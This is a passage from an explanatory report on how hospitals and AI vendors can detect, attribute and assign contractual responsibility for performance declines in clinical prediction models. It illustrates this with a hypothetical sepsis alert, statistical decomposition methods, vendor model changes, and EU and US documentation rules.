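In the example this is 1 − 12 / (21 + 9), or 60%. The hospital can't count prevented cases, so it has to estimate them from how many more patients it treats and how much the treatment helps. Suppose the hospital gave early treatment to 10% of patients before the alert and 16% afterwards, and early treatment lowers the risk of sepsis by 10 percentage points on average. The alert then prevented sepsis in 0.6% of the 1,500 patients, which is 9 cases.

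This correction closely tracked the true values in simulations, but its assumptions are demanding. The hospital needs an unbiased estimate of how much treatment helps, which is hard to get because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first. The method also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts. It covers only models that make one prediction per patient, whereas a sepsis alert recalculates its score throughout the stay. A hospital could not yet rely on the correction to settle a dispute with the builder of such an alert.

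Another option is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the alert cannot have changed. Feng and colleagues took this approach in 2022 and found that clinicians who trusted the model heavily treated nearly all the high-risk patients, which removed them from the monitored group. If the shift mainly affected high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to detect it. The problem would be severe for sepsis, since doctors give antibiotics to almost everyone they recognise as having it.

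Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six corrected monitoring procedures with a chart that ignored treatment. The team, half of whom worked at the FDA, simulated a readmission model whose predictions prompted follow-up appointments. The uncorrected chart detected the change fastest when risk changed for every patient, but this was partly because the measured positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began to act on the predictions. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. The best corrected procedure looked for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme. It worked about as well on ordinary data as in a simulated experiment that assigned follow-up at random.

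A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding the alert for a random sample of patients. This would give it outcomes that the alert hasn't influenced, but Ansari and colleagues point out that hiding the alert becomes hard to justify once staff rely on it. The builder could instead follow *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, which favours models that predict what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment, ideally trained on data from randomised trials. Such a model would give later checks a clearer target, but a hospital that has already bought an alert cannot convert it into this kind of model.

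### Which firm can run which method

| Method | Hospital alone | Builder alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input test against the hospital's own past | Yes | Only if it receives the inputs |
| Input test against the builder's data | Only with data or summaries from the builder | Only if it receives the inputs |
| Prevalence estimated from alerts | Yes, if it knows the sensitivity and specificity | Yes, if the software reports how many patients it scored and flagged |
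| Average thresholded confidence | Only with scores and the builder's confidence level | Only if it receives the scores |
| Control chart of sensitivity or PPV | Yes | No |
| Comparison between hospitals | No | Yes, if hospitals send their results |

The hospital has a great advantage in detecting shift because it holds the outcomes. It can compare them with the model's predictions, which is the only kind of check that detects every type of failure, and it knows which patients staff treated because of an alert. It needs the builder's help to compare its patients with those in the training data, but that can take very little data. For a population stability index (PSI), the builder would only have to send the share of its training patients in each bin, which reveals no individual's record.

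Koch and colleagues propose their shift detector as a tool for manufacturers, but a manufacturer can use it only if its customers send images. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, has proposed retesting AI devices periodically without requiring the builder to give the hospital its code or the hospital to give the builder patient data. The intervals would lengthen for devices that proved stable. This could avoid the confidentiality problem, but a decline can go unnoticed until the next retest.

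The builder can detect a shift sooner than any one hospital by pooling cases from many. Suppose it ships a faulty update that cuts sensitivity from 60% to 45% at ten hospitals like the invented one. Each hospital alone would need more than two months to collect 67 cases, but together they would have that many in a week. The builder can also see whether alert rates have jumped everywhere or at one site, which is a first clue to the cause. To pool outcomes, it needs the hospitals to send them and agree on a definition of sepsis. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* predicts that investigating an alarm will require the model's developer as well as the hospital's clinicians, IT staff and statisticians.

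A small hospital nearly has to pool its outcomes with the builder or with other hospitals. At three sepsis cases a month, it would take 22 months to collect 67 cases. Without pooling, its alert could lose a quarter of its sensitivity and probably nobody would notice for almost two years.

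## Tracing a decline to its cause

The hypothetical hospital can learn from monitoring that its alert catches 45% of sepsis cases instead of the 60% the builder reported, but not why. The two firms need the cause before they can repair the alert or argue about who pays. The hospital might have different patients, its laboratory might measure something differently, or the builder might have changed the model. Statisticians can narrow the search by dividing the fall in performance among causes, but the share they assign to each cause depends on choices they cannot settle from the data.

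### One fall, two ways to divide it

The builder's 60% detection rate was an average over two kinds of case. Two thirds of its sepsis patients had the condition on arrival, and the alert caught 70% of them. The rest developed sepsis in hospital, and the alert caught 40% of those. The invented hospital has the reverse mix, since 10 of its 30 sepsis patients a month arrive with the condition and 20 develop it later.

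| | Builder's test sites | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases present on arrival | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Sensitivity for these cases | 70% | 70% |
| Share of cases that began in hospital | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Sensitivity for these cases | 40% | 32.5% |
| Overall sensitivity | 60% | 45% |

The mix of cases differs, and the alert's sensitivity for sepsis that begins in hospital drops from 40% to 32.5%. Statisticians would provisionally call this drop a changed relation between inputs and outcome, because the alert does worse on the same type of case.

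An investigator can make these changes one at a time, but the order affects how much of the decline is attributed to each. Switching to the hospital's mix first, with the builder's sensitivities unchanged, gives 1/3 × 70% + 2/3 × 40%, or 50%. The mix then accounts for 10 points of the decline and the changed relation for the other 5. Starting with the changed relation gives 2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 32.5%, or 57.5%. The relation then accounts for 2.5 points and the mix for 12.5.

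Both calculations are correct. The new mix alone would cause a fall of 10 points, and the changed relation alone would cause a fall of 2.5. The remaining 2.5 points arise only because the hospital now has more of the patients on whom the alert got worse. Each calculation attributes those points to whichever change the investigator makes last. If a contract made the hospital responsible for any loss due to its patient mix, the order of calculation would determine whether it was responsible for two thirds of the fall or five sixths.

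The change in the relation could also be due to chance. The hospital would need about 150 cases of hospital-onset sepsis, which would take seven and a half months to accumulate, before a 95% confidence interval around 32.5% excluded the builder's 40%.

### Reweighting the records

Real patients differ in dozens of inputs, so an investigator can rarely sort them into two groups and do the sums by hand. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do the same job by reweighting records. Call the builder's data *P* and the hospital's data *Q*. Let R_P(*x*) and R_Q(*x*) be the average error for patients with inputs *x* in each, and let E stand for an average over the patients in the set named after it. The change in error then has three parts:

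E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The middle part is the changed relation, and the outer two are changes in mix. *S* is a shared mix that gives most weight to patients who are common in both sets:

*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) *q*(*x*) / [*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)]

The method needs a shared mix because investigators can compare the two relations only for types of patients that appear in both firms' data. If the builder never tested the alert on transplant patients, its data contain no old error rate for them.

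The calculation has four steps:

1. Pool both firms' records and train a classifier to tell which set each record came from.
2. Weight each builder record by the estimated probability that it came from the hospital, and each hospital record by the probability that it came from the builder. If one firm has more records, correct the weights for that.
3. Recalculate the average error in each weighted set.
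4. Subtract neighbouring figures to get the three parts.

In the running example, the shared mix is half and half. Moving from the builder's mix to the shared one lowers sensitivity from 60% to 55%. Changing the relation then lowers it to 51.25%, and moving from the shared mix to the hospital's lowers it to 45%. The mix therefore accounts for 11.25 points of the decline and the relation for 3.75, which is a third answer.

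Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone, the method attributed about 17 points of lost accuracy to people unlike those in the training data, and almost none to a change in how people's characteristics relate to employment. This diagnosis was correct, so the remedy was to collect data on older people. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, giving the older people more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

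The method works only for measures that average over individual patients. The firms can apply it to sensitivity by including only sepsis cases and counting each miss as an error. It does not work for AUROC, because AUROC compares pairs of patients.

### Shapley values over a causal graph

An investigator may want to distinguish more than two causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For example, arrows might run from age to vital signs, and from both to death. Each variable has a mechanism, meaning its distribution given its direct causes, and any of these mechanisms may have changed between the two sites.

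To divide the fall among the mechanisms, they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. With *n* mechanisms, the share of mechanism *d* is:

share(*d*) = Σ_A [|A|! (*n* − |A| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(A ∪ {*d*}) − *v*(A)]

Here A runs over every set of the other mechanisms, |A| is the number of mechanisms in it, and *v*(A) is the change in performance when only the mechanisms in A have changed. The formula averages what *d* adds over every possible order of changes. The running example has two orders, so the mix gets 11.25, the average of 10 and 12.5, and the relation gets 3.75, the average of 5 and 2.5. These figures match the reweighting result because the shared mix is exactly halfway between the two firms' mixes, but the two methods need not agree in general.

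Averaging removes the dependence on order by splitting the disputed 2.5 points equally. This equal split is a convention and does not show that two firms that each made one change would deserve equal blame for the overlap.

Performance figures alone cannot determine the graph. Zhang and colleagues construct two cases in which the same model loses the same amount of performance, but in one a shift in the outcome changed the inputs, and in the other the reverse happened. Identifying the change responsible therefore requires knowing which variable causes which. The method also assumes that the data include every variable in the graph, that mechanisms can change independently, and that whatever occurs at the new site also occurs in the builder's data. If one firm draws the graph after a dispute has begun, it can influence the shares by choosing the arrows.

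In a simulated deployment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict death in intensive care, using data from four hospitals in the American Midwest, and tested it on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They had first removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age should matter. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining removed 36.6% of the performance loss. This worked better than retraining on the few Southern patients alone.

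A sample of 250 encounters, which a small hospital could probably manage, would include only five sepsis cases at the hypothetical hospital. That is far too few to show how much each cause contributed to a fall in sensitivity.

### When the relation has not really changed

The label "changed relation" covers everything the chosen inputs fail to explain. Suppose half of the invented hospital's 20 monthly cases that began in hospital began on ordinary wards and half in intensive care, while four fifths of the builder's began on ordinary wards. At both places, the alert catches 45% of ward cases and 20% of intensive-care cases. These numbers reproduce the builder's 40% and the hospital's 32.5%. With this finer grouping, the relation has not changed, and the different mix of cases explains the whole 15-point fall.

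Cai and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose. They left education out of a model trained on data from West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and their method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and the outcome. After they added education to the inputs, a new model trained on West Virginia data scored 70% in Maryland.

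A fault in the data can look like either kind of change. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. Their method, SHIFT, uses the mix-first order but does not need a causal graph. It tests whether any sizeable group of patients has had a large loss of accuracy, and then which inputs could explain it. The leading candidate was the number of emergency visits, both as a change in mix and as a changed relation. Because it appeared as both, the researchers suspected that the field meant different things at the two hospitals, and they found that the hospitals had extracted it differently. After they corrected this, the change in mix no longer caused a significant loss in any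 group.

They used the statistics to identify which field to check, then found the cause in the extraction procedure. A weaker statistical result might not have led them to it. In simulations with 8,000 records per site, SHIFT detected a harmful change of mix in 94% of trials but a harmful change of relation in only 56%.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an investigator guesses the wrong cause, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a failed database link records active listeners as inactive. The model receives the same inputs in both cases.

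When listening had really changed, reweighting estimated the model's F1-score (a combination of sensitivity and PPV) with an average error of 0.01. When the link had failed, the error was 0.16, larger than the 0.09 error from assuming that performance had not changed. A method designed for recording faults did well on the failed link and badly on the real change. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both kinds of change on old records with known outcomes. This requires data pipeline logs to identify which faults to reproduce, but not recent outcomes.

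*ShapShift* (2026), which uses Shapley values to explain changes in a model's predictions, notes that earlier methods either depend on assumptions, such as a known causal structure, or divide a shift only coarsely. The choice among them also determines what the firms must share:

| Method | From the builder | From the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation by hand for a few groups | Share of cases and sensitivity in each group | The same figures |
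| Reweighting to a shared mix | Test records with inputs, outcomes and errors | The same for its own patients |
| Shapley values over a causal graph | Test records, the model or its predictions, and knowledge of what causes what | Records with outcomes, and knowledge of local practice |
| SHIFT | Test records with inputs, outcomes and errors | The same, plus the smallest group and loss that would matter clinically |
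| Separating patients from pipeline faults | Reference records with outcomes, and the model | Recent inputs and pipeline logs |

Only the calculation by hand lets the firms avoid exchanging patient records. For the other methods, the firms could combine their records in a secure shared system or through a third party.

### Who could have foreseen or corrected each cause

To assign responsibility, the firms need to know how much of the decline each cause accounts for, who could have expected that cause, and who can do something about it.

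| Cause | Best placed to foresee it | Best placed to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Different patient mix | The hospital, if the builder published results by group | The hospital, by changing the threshold or recalibrating; the builder, if the model ranks these patients badly |
| New laboratory equipment or coding | The hospital, which plans the change | The hospital, by remapping its data; the builder, if the model cannot accept the new values |
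| Changed workflow | The hospital, if it knows which routines affect the inputs | The hospital, by changing the alert's settings; the builder, by changing the inputs |
| Use outside the stated purpose | The hospital, if the builder stated the purpose clearly | The hospital, by stopping that use |
| Pandemic | Neither firm | The hospital, by pausing the alert; the builder, by retraining the model |
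| The builder's change to the model | The builder | The builder, by reversing it; the hospital, only if it can stay on the old version |

Several of these entries depend on what one firm had told the other. If the builder had published its sensitivities of 70% and 40%, the hospital could have weighted them by its own patient mix and expected 50% before it bought the alert. It would then have little excuse for not foreseeing 10 of the 15 points. If the builder published only the 60%, the hospital could not have calculated this, and the builder is largely responsible for the same 10 points. No method of attribution can distinguish these two situations, because the patient records are identical in both.

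When a change in workflow causes the decline, responsibility is harder to assign. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) logged an alert for failing circulation or breathing in an intensive-care unit in Bern. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, the predicted risk fell, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff could not have seen this at the bedside. If a hospital bought an alert with the same weakness and then tested its patients less often, the alert would miss more cases even if the patients were the same. The hospital would have made the change, but it could have foreseen the effect only if the builder had looked for the weakness and disclosed it.

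Some declines are not caused by a single event. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes how seven models for predicting acute kidney injury performed over nine years. They continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their calibration worsened because the frequency of injury and its relation to the inputs both changed. Such a decline can happen without either firm doing anything wrong. The hospital can recalibrate the scores itself if it can see them, so it is more useful to ask who had agreed to check the calibration.

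### Changes the builder makes after the sale

The builder can also cause a decline by changing the product, which is easiest when the model runs on the builder's or a cloud company's computers and customers use it over the internet. Noori and colleagues report that by May 2025 at least 377 US health systems and providers had tried or adopted generative AI tools from 49 companies. Where such a company relies on another firm's language model, the hospital has a contract with the company, which has its own contract with the firm that can change the model. The best-documented cases below come from software developers, who noticed changes in their own work. A hospital could face the same kinds of change but be less likely to notice them.

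**Retirements** are the easiest cause to trace, because the builder announces them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, but says previews may get as little as two weeks. On 11 December 2026 it will shut down the dated versions of GPT-5 and o3, six months after giving notice. In six months the invented hospital sees 180 sepsis cases, enough to measure a replacement's sensitivity only to within 7 percentage points either way.

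When a base model is retired, customers also lose the versions they fine-tuned from it. A hospital that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for its own notes will lose that version on 14 January 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops existing self-service customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs.

A customer with few cases can learn more by running the old and new models on the same stored patient records. Because the records are identical, any difference must come from the models. OpenAI recommends such a comparison, though it mentions outputs, delay and cost rather than patient outcomes. The customer must finish it before the old model becomes unavailable. The builder can do something similar before release. *TRACE* (2026) splits the change in error after a model is replaced into parts for the new model, the shift in its training inputs, and overfitting to either data set. One aim is to prevent a model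 updated for new patients from performing poorly at the hospital that used the old one.

**Redirections** are harder to notice, because requests to the old model still get an answer. In May 2025 Google began answering requests for a Gemini model labelled 25 March with a version labelled 6 May. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's forum, developers complained that they had no warning. One reported that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another found the newer version's name in the data returned with each answer, so a customer who had stored that field could have dated the change exactly.

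The developers had some notice. Google's terms allowed it to change preview models, as the complaint conceded, and a reply to arnaudsm on the forum Hacker News quotes the launch article as saying that the old version "now points to the most recent version". But a customer who had not read the article had reason to think that a dated name meant a fixed model. Google later redirected the May version too, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*. One developer in the earlier thread would have preferred the old model to go offline, because he would have known at once that something was wrong.

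Faults in the service can change a model's answers even when its name and parameters stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in how the company ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. One, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A routine change to the distribution of traffic then raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The peak was 0.18% for requests through Amazon's cloud service and below 0.0004% for those through Google's. Two hospitals using the same named model through different suppliers could therefore have given contradictory but accurate reports of its performance.

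Anthropic had trouble finding the bugs too. Its tests did not reproduce the decline, and its privacy rules limited when engineers could read the conversations involved. On 12 September, 38 days after the earliest bug began, Anthropic reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

A hospital could send the model the same 100 stored test cases every day and compare the answers. If the answers got worse, it could rule out a change in its patients as the cause. But at a fault rate of 0.8%, fewer than one of the 100 answers would be faulty each day on average, and a language model's answers vary even without a fault. The hospital would probably have noticed nothing until the rate rose.

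Changes to the product around a model can matter as much as changes to the model itself. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the company's products. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one test by 3%. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

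Customers who sent requests directly to the model, rather than through these products, were unaffected. The changes overlapped and reached different users at different times, so the decline looked general and inconsistent. A customer who logged only model names would have seen nothing unusual. To trace such a change, the customer also needs the product's version, settings and standing instructions, but the standing instructions are often available only to the builder.

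In all these cases, the builder or its service made the change, and customers could at most detect it. Responsibility is therefore clearer than for a shift in patients, provided someone can prove the change happened. How much notice the builder owes depends on the contract.

### The records an investigation needs

Most of the evidence has to exist before anyone suspects a problem.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Usual holder |
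|---|---|---|
| Version of the model and product, settings and standing instructions | Whether the builder changed anything | The builder; the hospital, if each answer reports them |
| Inputs exactly as the model received them | Whether units, codes or missing values were wrong | The hospital, or the builder if it runs the model |
| Scores for all patients, with times | Whether the model or the threshold failed | The firm that runs the software; the hospital, if it can export them |
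| Thresholds and muting rules, with dates | Whether alerts changed while scores did not | The hospital, unless the builder sets them |
| Changes to interfaces, laboratory equipment and codes | Whether the patients changed or only their data | The hospital's IT staff and laboratory; the builder, for its own interface |
| Outcomes and treatments | Which scores were wrong, and whether staff acted on them | The hospital |
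| Test results by patient group | What the builder knew before the sale | The builder |

Noori and colleagues propose a standard log, MedLog, to collect much of this. Each use of a model creates one record with nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal artifacts such as confidence estimates, the outputs, the outcomes, and user feedback. The software writes the early fields when the model runs and adds outcomes later. In one trial, a New York health system produced 2.9 million records in 244 days, so logging at this scale is practical for a large organisation.

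A log of individual uses does not cover everything in the table. Staff would have to log a new analyser or a changed threshold separately, with its date, because neither is a use of the model. MedLog also lets a hospital save space by sampling records according to risk, so the hospital may not keep the record of a patient whom the alert missed if that patient looked low-risk at the time.

Copying the model's inputs from the patient's chart months later is less reliable than storing them when the model runs, because laboratories may correct results afterward and staff may enter observations late. If the hospital kept only the chart, neither firm could show whether the model had made an error or had been given the wrong data.

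## Writing instructions for use and contract terms

When the hypothetical hospital's alert caught 45% of sepsis cases instead of 60%, the patient mix explained at least 10 of the 15 percentage points lost. Responsibility for those 10 points depended on whether the builder had published separate figures for sepsis present on arrival and sepsis that began in hospital. These figures belong in the instructions for use, the builder's written statement of the model's purpose, conditions, limits and required checks. The contract determines what the builder owes if the figures are wrong at the site.

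### What EU law requires in the instructions

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require builders of high-risk systems to supply instructions that deployers can understand. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the duty begins on 2 December 2027 for systems under the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws that includes the one on medical devices. The table lists the main requirements from the European Commission's *Article 13*, with invented entries for the sepsis alert.

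| What the instructions must contain | Possible entry for the invented alert |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Warns nurses in emergency departments and on wards of sepsis in adults |
| Expected accuracy and how the builder measured it | 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity for Sepsis-3 |
| Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy | PPV falls from 28% to 11% if prevalence falls from 6% to 2% |
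| Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" | 70% sensitivity for sepsis present on arrival, 40% for sepsis that begins in hospital |
| Specifications for input data, "when appropriate" | Lactate in millimoles per litre |
| Changes the builder has planned in advance, if any | Recalibration to the site's data every year |
| Maintenance and how often it is due | New sensitivity check every 369 cases |
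| How to collect and interpret logs, "where relevant" | Monthly export of every score with its time |

The words "when appropriate" weaken the two requirements that would most help a hospital foresee a shift. A builder could argue that separate figures for sepsis on arrival and sepsis that develops in hospital are not appropriate, because they describe stages of care rather than groups of people. The hospital could point out that the duty to disclose circumstances that affect accuracy has no such qualification, and that a builder knows of such a circumstance if it knows its alert catches 70% of one kind of case and 40% of another.

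Article 13 does not require a builder to test at a minimum number of hospitals or to report the range of results. A builder might therefore comply by reporting one average from one hospital, from which a buyer could learn little about how the model would perform at its own site.

### The American rule on source attributes

The United States has a similar list but is about to drop it. Since January 2025, companies with federally certified health-record software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they offer. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation, and the plan for maintaining and monitoring it.

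On 26 October 2026, the government adopted the proposal to remove this requirement as part of the HTI-5 rule. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, the audit office of Congress. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep the attributes up to date. The agency dropped other parts of its proposal, which would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule removed 14.

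Its reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal antidiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the main readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety staff. For distribution shift, the commenters have the better argument. A nurse responding to an alert has no use for a description of the training data, but a purchasing committee can compare that description with the hospital's own patients before the hospital signs a contract.

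HHS predicts in its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that developers will have more time to support providers' specific needs. Some may use that time to write better documents. But from 28 December, a hospital that wants the attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require them in the purchase contract and again with every update.

### What Epic's documents told buyers

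Epic was giving customers a "model brief" for each of its models years before the American rule. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 briefs from March 2021, including the one for sepsis, with 15 published guidelines. Together, the guidelines contained 220 different reporting items. The median brief included 39% of the items that applied to it.

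Epic documented how it built the models fairly well. All 12 briefs described the training data, the intended use and the AUROC. But only 67% gave a PPV and 42% a sensitivity, and none gave a confidence interval or any other measure of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% included warnings about when to stop using the model, or covered monitoring of its inputs and predictions. No builder could reasonably supply 220 items for every model, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge the burden. But a buyer worried about shift needs only a few of those items, and Epic left out several of them.

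Even a figure that does appear can mislead. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the Northwell review whose averages came up earlier, lists Epic's own figures alongside each outside result. For version 1 of the sepsis model, the 11 outside AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Differences in which scores the researchers counted probably explain part of the gap, as they did at Michigan, but a buyer could not have known this without Epic's counting rules.

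Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 for its readmission model, with a confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.74, from one site. Six of the seven external results were between 0.69 and 0.76. The seventh, from a small group of patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital, was 0.51. Epic's interval shows how precisely it measured the model at one site, but a buyer needs to know how much results vary between hospitals. Even without the small group, the external results covered a range about seven times as wide as Epic's interval.

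For version 2, Epic later advised disregarding scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count. This advice is much more useful because a hospital can act on it and can calculate from its own records how many patients it affects.

### Why good instructions can still leave a dispute

Instructions describe patients in words, such as "adults in emergency departments and on wards", but a model responds to combinations of inputs. The invented alert might work for patients over 75 and for patients on chemotherapy, yet fail for patients over 75 on chemotherapy. The builder cannot test every combination. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient produce 1,024 combinations, and the invented hospital's 360 sepsis cases a year would leave at least 664 without a case. The hospital could follow the instructions exactly and still use the alert on patients with combinations nobody has tested.

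A hospital also can't check some conditions without information from the builder. If the instructions restrict the alert to "patients similar to the training population", the hospital needs at least a summary of that population. If they require a sepsis prevalence above 4%, the hospital needs to know how the builder defined sepsis so that it can count cases the same way.

An instruction to "validate locally before use" leaves testing to the hospital, which may not be able to do it. A large academic centre may have statisticians who can run the test, but a hospital with three sepsis cases a month has too few for a reliable result, and the builder can work this out from the hospital's size before the sale. A builder that still gives such a hospital the instruction, without offering help, is mainly protecting itself.

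Staff will depart from instructions, often in ways the builder can predict. If clinicians rarely open a model's documentation during care, as the American agency found, they will not remember an exception listed in it during a night shift. Article 13 requires builders to describe the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but a description is a poor remedy where the builder could change the software. For example, the builder could make the software withhold a score until the blood count arrives, instead of telling nurses to ignore any earlier score. A builder that relied on the written warning would have a weak case against a hospital whose night staff missed it.

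Finally, instructions go out of date. The training data for version 1 of Epic's model ended in 2015, and more than 100 organisations were still using the model in August 2025. Even an accurate description of the training data would have been little help to those organisations in predicting how the model would perform on their current patients.

### Conditions that a hospital can test

These problems are a reason to write better instructions, because a hospital can act on a condition it can test. A testable condition includes a quantity the hospital can calculate from its own records, the method for calculating it, a limit, and the action to take when the result is outside that limit.

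*SMART*, a proposed template for documenting clinical models, shows how precisely a document can specify which patients a model is for. Its example documents a model that predicts flare-ups of the lung disease COPD over the next 12 months in hospital outpatients aged 40 or older with a confirmed diagnosis. The document identifies the diagnosis by a numbered code in OMOP, a common format for health records. A hospital that keeps its records in this format can find the eligible patients with a database query and turn the score off for everyone else.

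The invented builder could rewrite its own instructions in the same spirit:

| Vague instruction | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Results may vary with prevalence | Expect 28% of alerts to be true at 6% prevalence and 11% at 2% |
| Ensure that inputs are accurate | Send lactate in millimoles per litre; if the monthly median exceeds 4, stop and check the units |
| Use on patients similar to the training population | In training, 20% of patients were over 75; if your share exceeds 30%, repeat the silent test |
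| Validate locally before use | Run the alert silently until it has fired 150 times; do not switch it on if fewer than 9 alerts were true |

The last condition suits the hospital with 2% prevalence. About 16 of its 150 alerts should be true, and chance alone would produce fewer than 9 true alerts only about 2% of the time. Both hospitals can run the test, which takes the invented hospital four weeks and a hospital a tenth of its size nine months. However, it does not measure how many cases the alert misses.

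Testable conditions make it easier to assign responsibility to either firm. A hospital that skipped a four-week test has little excuse if the test would have revealed the problem. If the hospital passed every test and the alert still failed, the builder cannot blame the hospital for ignoring the instructions. This will sometimes happen, because a concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, as in the earlier fever example.

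### Who pays under the contract

A contract can turn the performance figures in the instructions into promises, or disclaim them. A performance warranty is a promise that the alert will meet a stated standard, such as 60% sensitivity. A disclaimer limits or withdraws such promises, for example by stating that the builder supplies the software "as is" or that clinicians make every final decision. One contract can contain both, so a hospital that reads only the technical appendix might wrongly think it has a guarantee.

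In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello advises hospitals to negotiate contracts that avoid disclaimers shifting liability to users. Disclaimers can also affect patients. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes a case in which a court dismissed a negligence claim against a developer partly because the developer's licence left final decisions to physicians.

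A liability cap limits how much one firm can owe the other. Suppose the hospital pays $100,000 a year for the alert, and the contract caps the builder's liability at one year's fees. A patient dies after the alert fails to fire, and the family wins $2 million from the hospital. Even if the builder accepts all the blame, it pays only $100,000, and the hospital owes the other $1.9 million. A hospital therefore gains very little from negotiating a strong warranty if it overlooks the cap.

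An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, including what it must pay patients. Mello and Guha suggest that the builder and the hospital indemnify each other. The builder would pay for errors in the model's output, and the hospital would pay for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. This division works well if the builder ships a faulty update or the hospital uses a model meant for adults on children.

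It works less well for distribution shift, because a single missed case can fit both descriptions. The model's output was wrong, but only because the hospital had used the model on patients unlike the builder's. The firms would still disagree about who was responsible, and their lawyers would argue about what "poor deployment" means.

They can avoid some of this by listing which causes each firm answers for. The hospital could answer for unreported changes to its laboratory equipment, codes and routines, and the builder for its updates and for weaknesses it knew about but did not disclose. A gradual change in the patients needs a separate term, because neither firm causes it. For instance, the builder might agree to recalibrate the model at a fixed price, with each firm bearing its own losses until then.

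Indemnities are also worth no more than the other firm can pay. Mello and Guha suggest that contracts should require a minimum level of insurance, which would matter most when a hospital buys from a small company.

### Who does the work under the contract

Compensation arrives after the harm, so a hospital may benefit more in practice from contract terms that help it find and fix a failure early.

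An update notice gives a hospital time to test a new version before the builder withdraws the old one. Notice periods are normally set in months, but how much a hospital can learn from the test depends on the number of cases. A hospital with three sepsis cases a month would see only 18 in six months. It would gain more from the right to run both versions on the same stored records, or to stay on the old version until the builder has results from similar sites.

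The hospital and the builder each have to have access to the other's data. The hospital needs every score, along with the time it was produced, the model version and the settings in force. Stanford HAI reports that Mello wants hospitals to document exactly which model version and software package they have deployed. The builder needs data on treatments and outcomes, because without it the builder can't retrain the model or challenge the hospital's figures. If the builder has promised a certain sensitivity but has no right to see outcomes, it must rely on the hospital to calculate whether the model achieved it.

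The 60 days allowed for a repair should begin when the hospital sends evidence of the decline, even if the firms later decide that the hospital must pay for the work. If the 60 days begin only when the firms agree on the cause, the builder can delay the repair by disputing the cause.

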